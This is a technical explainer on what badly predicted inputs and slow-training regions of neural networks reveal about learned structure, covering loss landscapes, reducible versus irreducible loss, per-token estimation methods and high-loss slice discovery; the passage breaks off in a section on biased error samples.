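# High-perplexity and high-viscosity regions in trained neural networks and what they indicate about learned structure

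## What are high-perplexity and high-viscosity regions?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and changes the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. High-perplexity regions are groups of inputs that the trained network predicts badly. "High-viscosity region" is a much looser term for a place where the network changes slowly during training. Both kinds of region might show what a network has learned, partly learned or missed.

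### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on the token that actually comes next is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model choosing evenly among k tokens has perplexity k. The average can hide large differences between tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.02, the average loss is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10, even though the second prediction was far worse than the first. Finding high-perplexity regions therefore requires looking at single tokens or small groups of them.

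A model can have high loss on an input even when it has learned everything it can about it. Take a text that records tosses of a fair coin. The best possible model gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. This loss is irreducible, because it comes from unpredictability in the data that no amount of training can remove. A worse model that always gives heads 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on heads and 2.30 on tails, or 1.20 on average. The extra 0.51 is reducible loss, which a better model could remove. Only reducible loss can point to unlearned content, meaning regularities in the data that the network has not yet captured. Low loss can also be misleading, since a network may reach it by memorisation, reproducing particular training examples instead of applying a rule that many examples share.

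### Inputs and weights are different spaces

The word "region" fits two quite different things here, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write the loss that training minimises as

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, the sum runs over m training examples, and ℓ is the loss on one example with input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ. Hold θ fixed and go through the examples, and the formula yields a list of losses, one for each input. High-perplexity regions belong to this list. Now hold the examples fixed and vary θ instead. Every setting of the weights gets a single number, the average loss over all the data, and this function of the weights is the loss landscape.

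The landscape has one dimension for each of the network's weights, of which there may be millions, so a plot can show only a slice of it. Researchers usually choose one setting of the weights, θ*, and two directions, δ and η, then plot L(θ* + αδ + βη) over a grid of values of α and β. A method that takes less compute plots the loss along the straight line between two settings of the weights. Li and colleagues warn that these one-dimensional plots make bumps and hollows hard to see, including some that show up in their two-dimensional plots.

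The whole network sits at one point in this landscape, and every input, easy or hard, contributes to the height of that point. A badly predicted input therefore has no location of its own, and linking a particular input to particular weights requires a further measurement.

### Slope and curvature

Gradient descent, the basic method of training, works from the slope of the landscape. The slope, or gradient, ∇L(θ) is a list with one entry per weight, each entry giving how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. One step of training moves every weight against its entry:

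new θ = θ − h ∇L(θ)

The number h is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a slope estimated from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. If the steps are very small, they approximate the smooth motion dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), along which the loss never increases, as Kovachki and Stuart (2019) note in *Continuous Time Analysis of Momentum Methods*.

Curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the curvature along it, positive where the loss bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. A direction is sharp if a small step along it changes the loss a lot, and flat if the same step hardly changes it.

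Points where the slope is zero are called critical points. *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014) classifies them by curvature. If every curvature is positive, the point is a local minimum, and any small step leads up. If every curvature is negative, it is a local maximum. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle, like the middle of a mountain pass, where some directions lead up and others lead down. A curvature of exactly zero leaves the type undetermined. One possibility is what the paper calls a gutter, a connected set of points that are all equally good minima. The paper's example is the ring at the bottom of a wine bottle.

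Near a critical point, the loss is roughly its value there plus ½ Σ λᵢvᵢ², where λᵢ is the curvature along direction i and vᵢ is the distance from the point in that direction. The slope along direction i is λᵢvᵢ, so gradient descent takes small steps in directions with little curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, each step halves the distance to a minimum. With a curvature of 0.01, halving the distance takes about 690 steps. Leaving a saddle can be just as slow. If the curvature in a downward direction is −0.01, the weights take about 690 steps to double their distance from the saddle.

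Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddles of this sort are a bigger obstacle to training than bad local minima. The landscape around a high-loss saddle can be so nearly flat that training seems to have reached a minimum when it hasn't. They tested their argument on a small network trained on shrunken images from two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The critical points they found had many curvatures near zero, and those with higher loss had more downward directions. However, they found these points with the Newton method, which moves toward critical points of every kind, so ordinary training may not pass near the same ones.

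Pascanu and colleagues use "plateau" for a nearly flat area of the loss landscape. People who watch training curves also use it for a period when the loss barely falls. The two often occur together, but from here on "plateau" means the period of training.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows all of this has two weights, a and b. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, so the whole network amounts to multiplication by f = ab. Suppose the correct factor is s. Then a natural loss is

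L = ½(s − ab)²

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this simple loss (up to a constant) from a larger network with a hidden layer. Their network was linear, so each layer only multiplies and adds. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the relation between inputs and outputs splits into independent components, each with a strength s. For suitable starting weights, each component has its own pair a and b that follows this loss. In simulations that began from small random weights, the learning curves stayed close to the formula. The example shows that this behavior is possible, but it is little evidence that the behavior is typical, because linear networks cannot represent most of what practical networks compute.

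The slope has two entries, −b(s − ab) for a and −a(s − ab) for b. Set s = 1 and compare four settings of the weights:

| a, b | Factor ab | Loss | Size of slope | The two curvatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 and 1 |
| 3, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.11 and 9.11 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 2 |
| 10, 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 100.01 |

At a = b = 0 the network has learned nothing, but the slope of the loss is zero because each weight's slope contains the other weight as a factor. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. The point is a saddle, with one negative curvature and one positive. The loss falls when a and b increase or decrease together, and rises when they move in opposite directions. Saxe and colleagues call the saddle an unstable fixed point, because even the slightest push along the downward direction makes the weights move away from it. How long this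 takes depends on s and on the size of the push.

The perfect solutions are all the pairs with ab = 1. They form a curve through points such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1), because multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the product unchanged. The loss is constant along this curve, which makes it a gutter in the sense of Pascanu and colleagues. It is also the simplest case of degeneracy, the freedom to change weights without changing the loss. The loss rises as you move off the curve, gently at (1, 1) and steeply at (10, 0.1).

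So high loss and flatness are separate properties. The slope is zero both at the saddle, where the network has learned nothing, and all along the curve, where it has finished learning. The settings (0, 0) and (3, 0) compute the same function, multiplying every input by zero, so their losses are identical on every input. Yet training stays at (0, 0) and immediately moves away from (3, 0). A high loss does not constrain the slope, but a loss of zero can. If the loss cannot go below zero, its slope is zero wherever it reaches zero, so a perfect solution is always a critical point.

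A network in a flat region may have finished learning or not yet started, which makes it seriously difficult to infer learned structure from regions of weight space where training is slow. The loss distinguishes the two cases here because the lowest achievable loss is known to be zero, but nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for real text in advance.

### What "viscosity" has meant

In physics, viscosity is a fluid's resistance to flow, and the drag on a body moving slowly through a viscous fluid is proportional to the body's speed. Neural network researchers have borrowed the word several times with different meanings, and machine learning has no agreed definition of it.

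The oldest of these uses concerns momentum, a common addition to gradient descent in which each step also carries over a fixed fraction of the previous one. Qian (1999), in *On the Momentum Term in Gradient Descent Learning Algorithms*, compared the weights to a particle moving through a viscous medium, pulled along by the slope, with the momentum setting in the role of the particle's mass. In symbols,

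mass × acceleration = −slope − γ × velocity

where γ is the drag coefficient. Near a minimum the particle behaves like a set of damped springs, and on Qian's analysis momentum speeds up training by bringing some of these springs closer to the damping at which they settle fastest. Kovachki and Stuart, who trace the comparison back to the mathematician Boris Polyak in 1964, later found it misleading for momentum as people normally use it. If the carried-over fraction stays fixed while the learning rate shrinks, the mass shrinks too, and what remains is ordinary gradient descent run faster (ten times faster for the common fraction of 0.9). They add that with the learning rates people actually use, momentum still makes a practical difference.

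Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe plain gradient descent as the case of extremely high damping, where a ball in a thick fluid stops as soon as nothing pushes it. This drag comes from the training method and is the same everywhere in the landscape, so viscosity in Qian's sense cannot pick out a region.

A small slope and high drag can both make a particle move slowly. According to course notes from the Predictive Science Lab, a particle on a gentle, steady slope speeds up until it reaches a final velocity, which is higher when the drag coefficient is smaller. Setting the acceleration to zero in the equation above gives this velocity as the slope divided by γ. A slope of 0.01 with a drag of 1 therefore produces the same speed, 0.01, as a slope of 1 with a drag of 100. The first case is like a ball on an almost level table, and the second is like a ball on a steep hill under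 honey. Their speed alone can't distinguish them, so one has to measure the slope too.

In plain gradient descent, the learning rate plays the role of 1/γ in that formula. If all the weights share one learning rate, any difference in speed between two places in the landscape comes from the slope. A weaker response to the same slope must have another cause, such as a lower learning rate for some layers or an optimiser (the program that computes the steps) that rescales each weight's step separately.

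Chaudhari, Oberman and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Relaxation*, use "viscous" for something that makes training easier. They start from the loss f as a function of the weights and let it change according to an equation that mathematicians call the viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

∂u/∂t = −½|∇u|² + (1/2β) Δu, with u = f at t = 0

Here t measures how much the loss has been smoothed, not training time. The last term, Δu, is the viscous term. It adds up the curvatures in all directions, lowering peaks and filling in narrow pits. In the resulting landscape, the height of each point is a kind of soft average over its neighbourhood, with low-loss neighbours counting most. In a one-dimensional illustration, Chaudhari and colleagues took a bumpy loss on which noisy gradient descent stayed stuck in a local minimum. The viscous equation turned it into a single bowl with its bottom close to the best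 point of the original. Without the viscous term, the equation left several dips, and descent was slower. Solving the equation directly is infeasible for millions of weights, so their algorithm approximates the smoothed slope by averaging over short bursts of noisy steps. More viscosity here means a smoother landscape rather than slower movement.

*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026) uses the same equation, but viscosity has yet another meaning there. The paper studies layers that compute a soft maximum, ε log Σ exp(zⱼ/ε), where each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the inputs. For values of 1 and 0, the result is 1.00 when ε is 0.1, which is almost exactly the larger value, and 1.31 when ε is 1, because both values contribute. The paper proves that the output of such a layer matches a solution of a viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equation with ε as the viscosity.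 This equation is defined over the inputs, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues' is defined over the weights. Viscosity here describes how smooth the trained network's function is, so a network could be very viscous in this sense and still train quickly.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) uses "viscosity" in the sense closest to the everyday one. The paper studies how three open language models respond to a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. Pollanen uses the word informally for the resistance of a particular model, or of a particular ability within it, to being reorganised by that training. He does not quantify it, and describes his physics vocabulary as "an organizing framework, not a thermodynamic assertion." This is a reasonable use of metaphor, but it leaves open what someone else should measure to agree or disagree.

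Slow change under training can mean at least three measurable things, and a claim about viscosity needs to say which:

1. The slope is small. One measures the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. The response to the slope is weak. One measures how far the weights move for a given slope.
3. A behaviour resists retraining. One measures how much new training it takes to change what the network does on a chosen test.

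Resistance to retraining differs from the others because retraining usually brings new data, which changes the loss landscape. If the two-weight network finishes learning s = 1 at the point (1, 1) and the target then changes to s = 2, the slope at that point rises from zero to 1.41 before the weights have moved. If the network had finished at (10, 0.1) instead, with the same factor and the same zero loss, the slope would rise to 10. In both cases the network can start learning again, even though it had stopped moving under the old data.

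## How much of the high loss on an input could the model have learned away?

Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word on a web page, so researchers can't calculate its irreducible loss directly, as they could for a fair coin. They have to estimate how much of a model's loss is reducible, and their methods all use the same piece of algebra.

### Entropy and divergence

Take one context, meaning the text that comes before the token to predict. Let p(y) be the true probability that token y comes next, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y), where the sum runs over all tokens y. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits this into two terms:

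−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The term −Σ p(y) log p(y) is the entropy of the data in that context. It does not contain q, so no change to the model can lower it. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Averaged over all contexts, the entropy is the irreducible loss and the divergence is the reducible loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) starts from this split and, like much of the literature, calls uncertainty from the data "aleatoric" and uncertainty from the model's ignorance "epistemic".

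Suppose a model gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each in two texts. The first text records which way a tossed coin rolled, and either word is equally likely, so the entropy is 0.69 and the divergence is zero. The second is a list that strictly alternates between "left" and "right", so the context determines the next word. The entropy is then zero and the divergence is log(1/0.5), or 0.69. The model has the same loss and a perplexity of 2 in both cases, but it could learn to reduce them only on the alternating list.

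Checking the model's calibration would not show how much of the loss it could have learned away. A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 turn up 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A model that answers 0.5 throughout the alternating list is perfectly calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a more extreme example of a calibrated model, a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. They show that the reducible loss of a calibrated model equals the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the model's output.

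The split applies to expected loss, and the loss on a single token can be far from its expected value. If a biased coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best possible model has a loss of 0.11 on heads and 2.30 on tails, and its expected loss is the entropy, 0.33. A single loss of 2.30 is therefore not evidence that the model failed to learn something.

The entropy also depends on what context the predictor can see. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) uses m-local entropy, the entropy that remains when the predictor sees only the last m − 1 symbols. If the previous item of the alternating list is hidden, both options for the next item are equally likely. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes gaps that more context could fill, such as a missing fact, from ambiguity that no context would resolve, as in creative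 writing. It also notes that many different programs can satisfy one specification. The next token of a program, such as a variable name, can therefore be unpredictable even where the program's behaviour is fully determined.

### Estimating the irreducible loss of a whole text

The surest way to know the entropy is to generate the data yourself. In a first-order Markov source, each symbol depends only on the one before it. If such a source has two symbols and repeats the previous one 90% of the time, its entropy is 0.33 nats per symbol, and any expected loss above that is reducible.

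Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained language models on Markov sources that ranged from almost deterministic to almost random. The models went through the same 2 million tokens many times. Shin and Kim then split the final loss on held-out data (data kept out of training) like this:

final loss = entropy + approximation + estimation + memorisation

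The approximation term is the excess loss that remains for a model of the same size even with abundant data. The estimation term is the further excess, measured at the model's minimum loss, that comes from having little data. The memorisation term is the rise in loss after that minimum. Shin and Kim attribute this rise to memorisation partly because the loss on the training data fell far below the entropy of the source, which no model can achieve on fresh data. With abundant data, the loss rose by at most 0.004 after its minimum.

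The split matters for choosing a remedy. When Shin and Kim replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones during training, the memorisation term shrank by 58–62% on two of the three sources they analysed this way, while the minimum loss stayed the same. Some of the reducible loss was therefore damage from training too long on too little data, rather than a regularity the model had yet to find. The method's obvious weakness is that the exact floor is available only because the data are artificial, and real language is nothing like a Markov source.

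For real text, researchers extrapolate. They measure the loss of models of increasing size on the same text and look for the level at which the curve would flatten out. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the one before, have losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25. Each improvement is half the previous one. If that continues, the loss approaches 2.0, and the largest model has 0.25 of reducible loss left. The usual formula is

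L(N) = E + A N^(−η)

where N is the number of weights, E is the estimated floor, and A and η describe how fast the excess shrinks. The made-up losses above correspond to η = 0.30.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted this formula to 77 saved versions of public models and 98 of their own character-level models, all tested on the same recent web text. They used a floor of 0.317 per byte of text, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The better the model, the more its estimated reducible loss depends on the floor. For example, a model with a loss of 0.40 per byte would have a reducible loss of 0.14 with the lowest floor and 0.07 with the highest. They name uncertainty about the floor as the most important limitation of their results. Extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues well beyond the largest model tested, and that its limit is the entropy of the text rather than some weakness that all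 the models share.

Disagreement between models gives a lower bound on the reducible loss, even when the irreducible loss is unknown. The earlier model gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss of a fair coin, for an average loss of 1.20. A second model that always gives tails 0.9 has the same loss. Averaging their log probabilities and rescaling gives each side 0.5, which lowers the loss to 0.69, so at least 0.51 of the models' average loss was reducible. If both models give heads 0.9, averaging them doesn't lower the loss, even though the same 0.51 is reducible.

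Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call these the visible and invisible parts of the reducible loss. In the model families they tested, the visible part shrank with size as N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20, and the invisible part shrank faster. On these figures, disagreement should reveal a growing share of the reducible loss in larger models, though how fast the share grows again depends on the floor. The models also need separate training histories. The paper's fitted formula predicts that copies of a model that split halfway through training disagree about 63% less than independently trained models.

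### Estimating it for single tokens

An average loss floor doesn't show which tokens have reducible loss. Two models can have similar average estimates but different estimates for individual tokens. *Know Your Limits* (2025) compared per-token entropy estimates from two different kinds of model that compressed text almost equally well overall. A linear fit between the two explained only about a third of the variation (R² = 0.329).

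One way to estimate this for single tokens is to use a larger model as a proxy for the truth. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, did this with pairs of models from the same family, such as LLaMA with 7 billion and 65 billion weights. They started with tokens where the small model was uncertain, for example where its output entropy was between 2 and 3 bits (a bit is 0.69 in natural-log units). They labelled this uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy on the same token was near zero, and aleatoric if it was in the same range as the small model's. In their example, the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" depends on knowledge, whereas "Vänern is" has many natural continuations.

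They then tested whether the small model's internal activity already contained this distinction. They trained a linear probe, which classifies tokens using a weighted sum of the small model's internal values, to predict the labels on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random token of one type above a random token of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the 7-billion and 65-billion pair, the probe reached 0.93, while the small model's entropy reached only 0.54. The same probe scored 0.79 on code. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance because the test left out every token on which the large model was moderately uncertain. With those tokens included, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

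In another test, which needs no large model, Ahdritz and colleagues put one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt as if it came from another document, then asked the question again. The model should copy the guess if it lacks a fact and ignore it if the answer is truly random. A small model trained on artificial questions did this, copying the guess when the answer was fixed but not when it was redrawn at random each time. With LLaMA 7B on real text, the AUC was about 0.7. With the Pythia family it was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than the baseline, so this is not yet a general test.

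The large-model method assumes that the large model's predictions are close to the truth. Where the large model hasn't learned the pattern either, its uncertainty makes a learnable token look random, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. A random token can also look learnable, because the large model can be confident and wrong, and their labels use its confidence without checking whether its prediction is correct. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead measured the KL divergence from a larger reference model, which gives each context an amount of reducible loss rather than a label. These amounts changed with the choice of reference model. At larger model sizes, disagreement between models predicted them better than the model's entropy or a linear probe like the one Ahdritz and colleagues used.

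The reference doesn't have to be larger. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, wanted to find the training examples that would most improve a model on held-out data. Trying out every example would take far too long. By Bayes' rule, however, an example helps predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help predict the example. The benefit of training on an example can therefore be written as

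current model's loss on it − loss on it of a model that has also trained on the held-out data

In practice, they trained a separate, often smaller, reference model on the held-out data alone, subtracted its loss from that of the model being trained, and called the difference the reducible holdout loss. An example with a wrong label has a high loss under both models, so the difference is small. These shortcuts make the ranking of examples less accurate. On a simple digit-recognition task, its correlation with the ranking from the most faithful version was 0.75 after the first shortcut and 0.51 after the last. Unlike a KL divergence, the difference can also be negative, because the reference model may have a higher loss than the model being trained.

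The experiments with reducible holdout loss are the best evidence here that high loss is a poor guide to what is left to learn. When 10% of examples were given random labels, choosing examples by high loss selected far more of the wrong labels than choosing at random. On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million web images with many wrong labels, training on random examples took 30 passes through the data to reach 69% accuracy. Choosing by reducible holdout loss took two passes, and choosing by high loss never reached that accuracy.

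Still, the "irreducible" loss in this method is just the loss the reference model has left after training on its own data. Mindermann and colleagues note that unusual examples get a high reference loss because the held-out set contains few like them. That suits their purpose, since rare examples have little effect on average accuracy. But it is a problem for anyone looking for unlearned content, because a rare but learnable regularity will look like noise.

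The history of a token's loss is a further clue. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, continued the training of a language model with 1.1 billion weights on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens, and then fitted a straight line to each token's losses:

| Loss history | Rule | Share of tokens |
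|---|---|---|
| Falling | Fitted loss drops by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Rising | Fitted loss rises by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Staying low | Smaller change, final loss at or below the average | 51% |
| Staying high | Smaller change, final loss above the average | 11% |

The losses that fell during training were reducible, since the model reduced them. Lin and colleagues think the tokens whose loss stayed high probably reflect randomness in the data. Most of the tokens they examined with fluctuating losses came from messy material such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references. This gives some support to their explanation, but a flat loss history, like a flat spot in the loss landscape, can have more than one cause. Loss could also stay flat because a regularity is too hard for a model of this size to learn, or too rare in 15 billion tokens.

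They then trained only on the 60% of tokens with the largest excess loss over a reference model. Average accuracy on nine maths tests rose to 38.1%, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training on the same text. This is some evidence that excess loss identifies what is learnable, but much of the gain seems likely to have come from curated data. The reference model had trained on hand-picked and machine-written maths, so a large excess may also have marked the tokens most like good maths solutions. Without such curated data, the best average gain was 3.3 points.

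### Confident errors and real choices

A model's uncertainty can be computed without knowing the right answer, but it can't replace loss because a model can be confident and wrong. If a model assigns probability 0.98 to a wrong token, 0.01 to the right one, and 0.01 to a third, its entropy is only 0.11 but its loss is 4.61. A search for uncertain tokens would skip this one, as Ahdritz and colleagues' method does by design.

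A single confident miss may also be bad luck, since an outcome with a probability of 0.01 should happen one time in a hundred. Counting how often such outcomes occur over many predictions shows whether the confidence was justified. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues corrected the probabilities of 45 saved versions of public models for mismatches between confidence and accuracy, and the loss fell by less than 0.34%. Systematic overconfidence therefore explains little of these models' average loss, but it could still be serious on particular inputs. Suppose a model is 90% confident on two equally common types of question, and is right every time on one and 80% of the time on the other. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so finding the overconfidence on the second type would require grouping the errors by question type.

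High uncertainty can also be harmless or even useful. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced while working on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens, which Wang and colleagues call forks, were often words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", which begin a new step or change its direction. The most certain tokens tended to finish a word or a formula.

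To test whether forks matter, Wang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random when raised. Lowering it only at the forks hurt accuracy more than lowering it only elsewhere. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each final answer and training makes the steps of correct solutions more likely. When the updates used only the most uncertain 20% of tokens, the 32-billion-weight model averaged 70.7% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 66.6% with all tokens. For the 8-billion-weight model, the scores were closer, at 54.2% and 53.7%. An experiment with a Llama model also favoured the forks, but Wang and colleagues find it less convincing because the model's scores were so low.

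This doesn't show that the entropy at a fork is reducible loss. The model generated the text itself, so there is no true next token to compare with, and several next steps may lead to a correct solution. If the uncertainty at forks came mostly from what the model had yet to learn, training that improves its maths should remove it. In the 14-billion-weight model, the uncertainty mostly remained. About 87% of the most uncertain positions were the same after training as before, and entropy tended to rise most where it was already high. Training at the forks clearly helped, but it doesn't seem to have done so by removing the uncertainty.

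### Tokenisation and rare strings

The loss on a token also depends on how the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides the text. Suppose a model gives a surname a probability of 0.01. As a single token, the name has a loss of 4.61 and a perplexity of 100. If the tokeniser cuts the name into two pieces, and the model is certain of the second once it has seen the first, the losses are 4.61 and 0, and the perplexity over the two tokens is 10. The model predicts the name equally well in both cases.

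*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes how to convert a model to a smaller set of tokens, down to single bytes, without changing the text it generates. Comparisons between models with different tokenisers should therefore use loss per byte, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do. Reversible tokenisation of text redistributes entropy among the tokens without changing the total, but tokenisation that discards detail can change the total. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which studies robots whose movements are encoded as tokens, treats the entropy of those tokens as a shared floor on the loss of every model trained on them, and notes that a different tokeniser can change this floor.

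Rare strings are the hardest case. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) measures both the average loss on each vocabulary item and its total loss over all occurrences, and the two measures can rank vocabulary items in opposite orders. A token that makes up 5% of a text and has an average loss of 1 contributes 0.05 to the overall loss per token, while one that occurs once in a million tokens and has a loss of 12 contributes 0.000012. A model could therefore learn thousands of rare names without much effect on its overall perplexity.

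The methods for single tokens are also most likely to disagree about rare strings, such as the name of a village's mayor. A large reference model's training data may include the name, which would make the small model's loss look reducible. A modest held-out set probably doesn't include it, so a reference model trained on that set would make the same loss look irreducible. The token's loss may also stay high throughout training. A random ten-digit phone number has an entropy of 23.0 nats on its first appearance, and general learning can't lower that. If the number appears again further down the page, the model can copy it, and the loss should be close to zero. A loss close to zero on the first appearance would mean that the number was in the training data.

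## Do high-loss inputs fall into groups that name what is missing?

A single badly predicted input reveals little about what a network has failed to learn, but a feature shared by many such inputs might indicate which skill or knowledge is missing. For example, a network that classifies product reviews might do well on average but badly on every review in Spanish. Researchers call a group of inputs that share a feature a slice, and have built methods for finding high-loss slices that nobody thought to check in advance.

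### Searching for compact regions of high loss

Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. In the last hidden layer, inputs that are alike in ways that matter for the task tend to lie close together. High-loss inputs can therefore form a literal region in that layer's space, even though they have no location in weight space.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search these points for a ball in which the average loss is as high as possible. An input at position xᵢ gets the weight

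kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the ball and a larger τ makes the ball smaller. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, while keeping the total weight Σ kᵢ at or above a minimum S.

The minimum stops the search from settling on a lone outlier. Suppose S is 2.5, and three neighbouring inputs have losses of 3, 3 and 2 and weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.75. Their weights add up to exactly 2.5, which meets the minimum, and their weighted average loss is 2.7. An isolated input with a loss of 8 has a weight of at most 1, so a ball around it must grow to include other inputs, whose losses may be low.

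The search starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset and gradually shrinks the ball. To find another group, the algorithm lowers the losses of the inputs already covered and searches again. d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, because they could see no common theme in the smallest groups and the largest included too much. Group size therefore partly reflects what a person can recognise.

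For a network that predicted perceived gender from photographs of faces, the groups included side views, young children, faces in shadow, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they included tools, dogs and green plants, where the network recognised the general type but had trouble picking the exact class. On Amazon reviews, the first group was in Spanish, and the network, which was trained only on English sentences, consistently classified these reviews as negative. Results on two other datasets, one of reading-comprehension questions and one of chest X-rays, were ambiguous according to d'Eon and colleagues.

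Grouping seems to filter out some noise. The individual Amazon reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint about a waste of money with a four- or five-star rating. Someone who read only those reviews would have found customers' rating mistakes and missed the model's trouble with Spanish.

D'Eon and colleagues evaluated their method by comparing it with ordinary clustering, which ignores the losses. On three of four datasets, the method's first group had a higher average loss than any of the clusters. This shows that the method finds regions of high loss, but it doesn't test the descriptions of the groups, which they wrote after looking through the images or the most frequent words. They could partly check the descriptions for the face dataset, because its age and race labels confirmed the demographic patterns.

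The choice of representation also limits what the search can find. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of Waterbirds, a dataset in which a network can reach high training accuracy by recognising land or water in the background instead of the bird. Such a network's representations would mostly describe backgrounds, so searching them could hardly separate one type of bird from another. This is a serious problem when looking for unlearned content, because a feature the network never learned to represent can't help to group its errors.

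### Planted slices

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gets around this by using representations from another model, such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. Domino fits a mixture of groups to the data, each with its own typical position, true label and prediction. One setting controls the weight of labels and predictions relative to position, and so how far the method favours shared errors over shared appearance. Domino then names each group automatically by subtracting the average position of the group's most common class from the group's own average and picking the phrase that best matches the difference.

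Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested whether the groups were the right ones. They set up 1,235 cases with a known slice on which a model did badly, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slices were of three kinds:

- Rare slices were subclasses that made up only 1–10% of their class in the training data.
- Correlation slices came from a misleading cue. A model can learn to detect collapsed lungs by looking for the chest drain used to treat them, for example, and then miss patients without one.
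- Noisy-label slices had an unusual share of wrong labels.

The evaluation scored each method by the share of its ten highest-ranked inputs that belonged to the planted slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the correct name first among thousands of phrases for 35–41% of the slices, depending on the kind of slice.

All three kinds of slice can appear as a coherent group with high loss, but they indicate different things about what the network has learned. In a rare slice, the network may well lack something it would learn from more examples. In a correlation slice, it has learned the wrong rule. With noisy labels, it may have learned exactly the pattern in the labels it was given. Domino's output doesn't distinguish these cases, and Eyuboglu and colleagues could do so only because they had planted the slices themselves.

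Success also depends heavily on the test. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, trained networks on artificial images of simple shapes and deliberately mislabelled some kinds of image, such as those with both a square and a circle. The Spotlight found 79% of the resulting blind spots and Domino found 64%. On real photographs, the figures fell to 14% and 38%, even with a looser standard for counting a blind spot as found. The photograph figures may somewhat understate how well the methods work, because those networks probably had natural blind spots as well, and finding one of those earned no credit. A common failure on the artificial images was to merge several blind spots into one group, which could lead someone to give separate problems a single name.

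### Names that fit the group but not the network

A method that searches for errors returns a biased sample. Plumb and colleagues imagine a network that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a search returns only the 10% the network got wrong, one might conclude that it can't handle such photographs at all.

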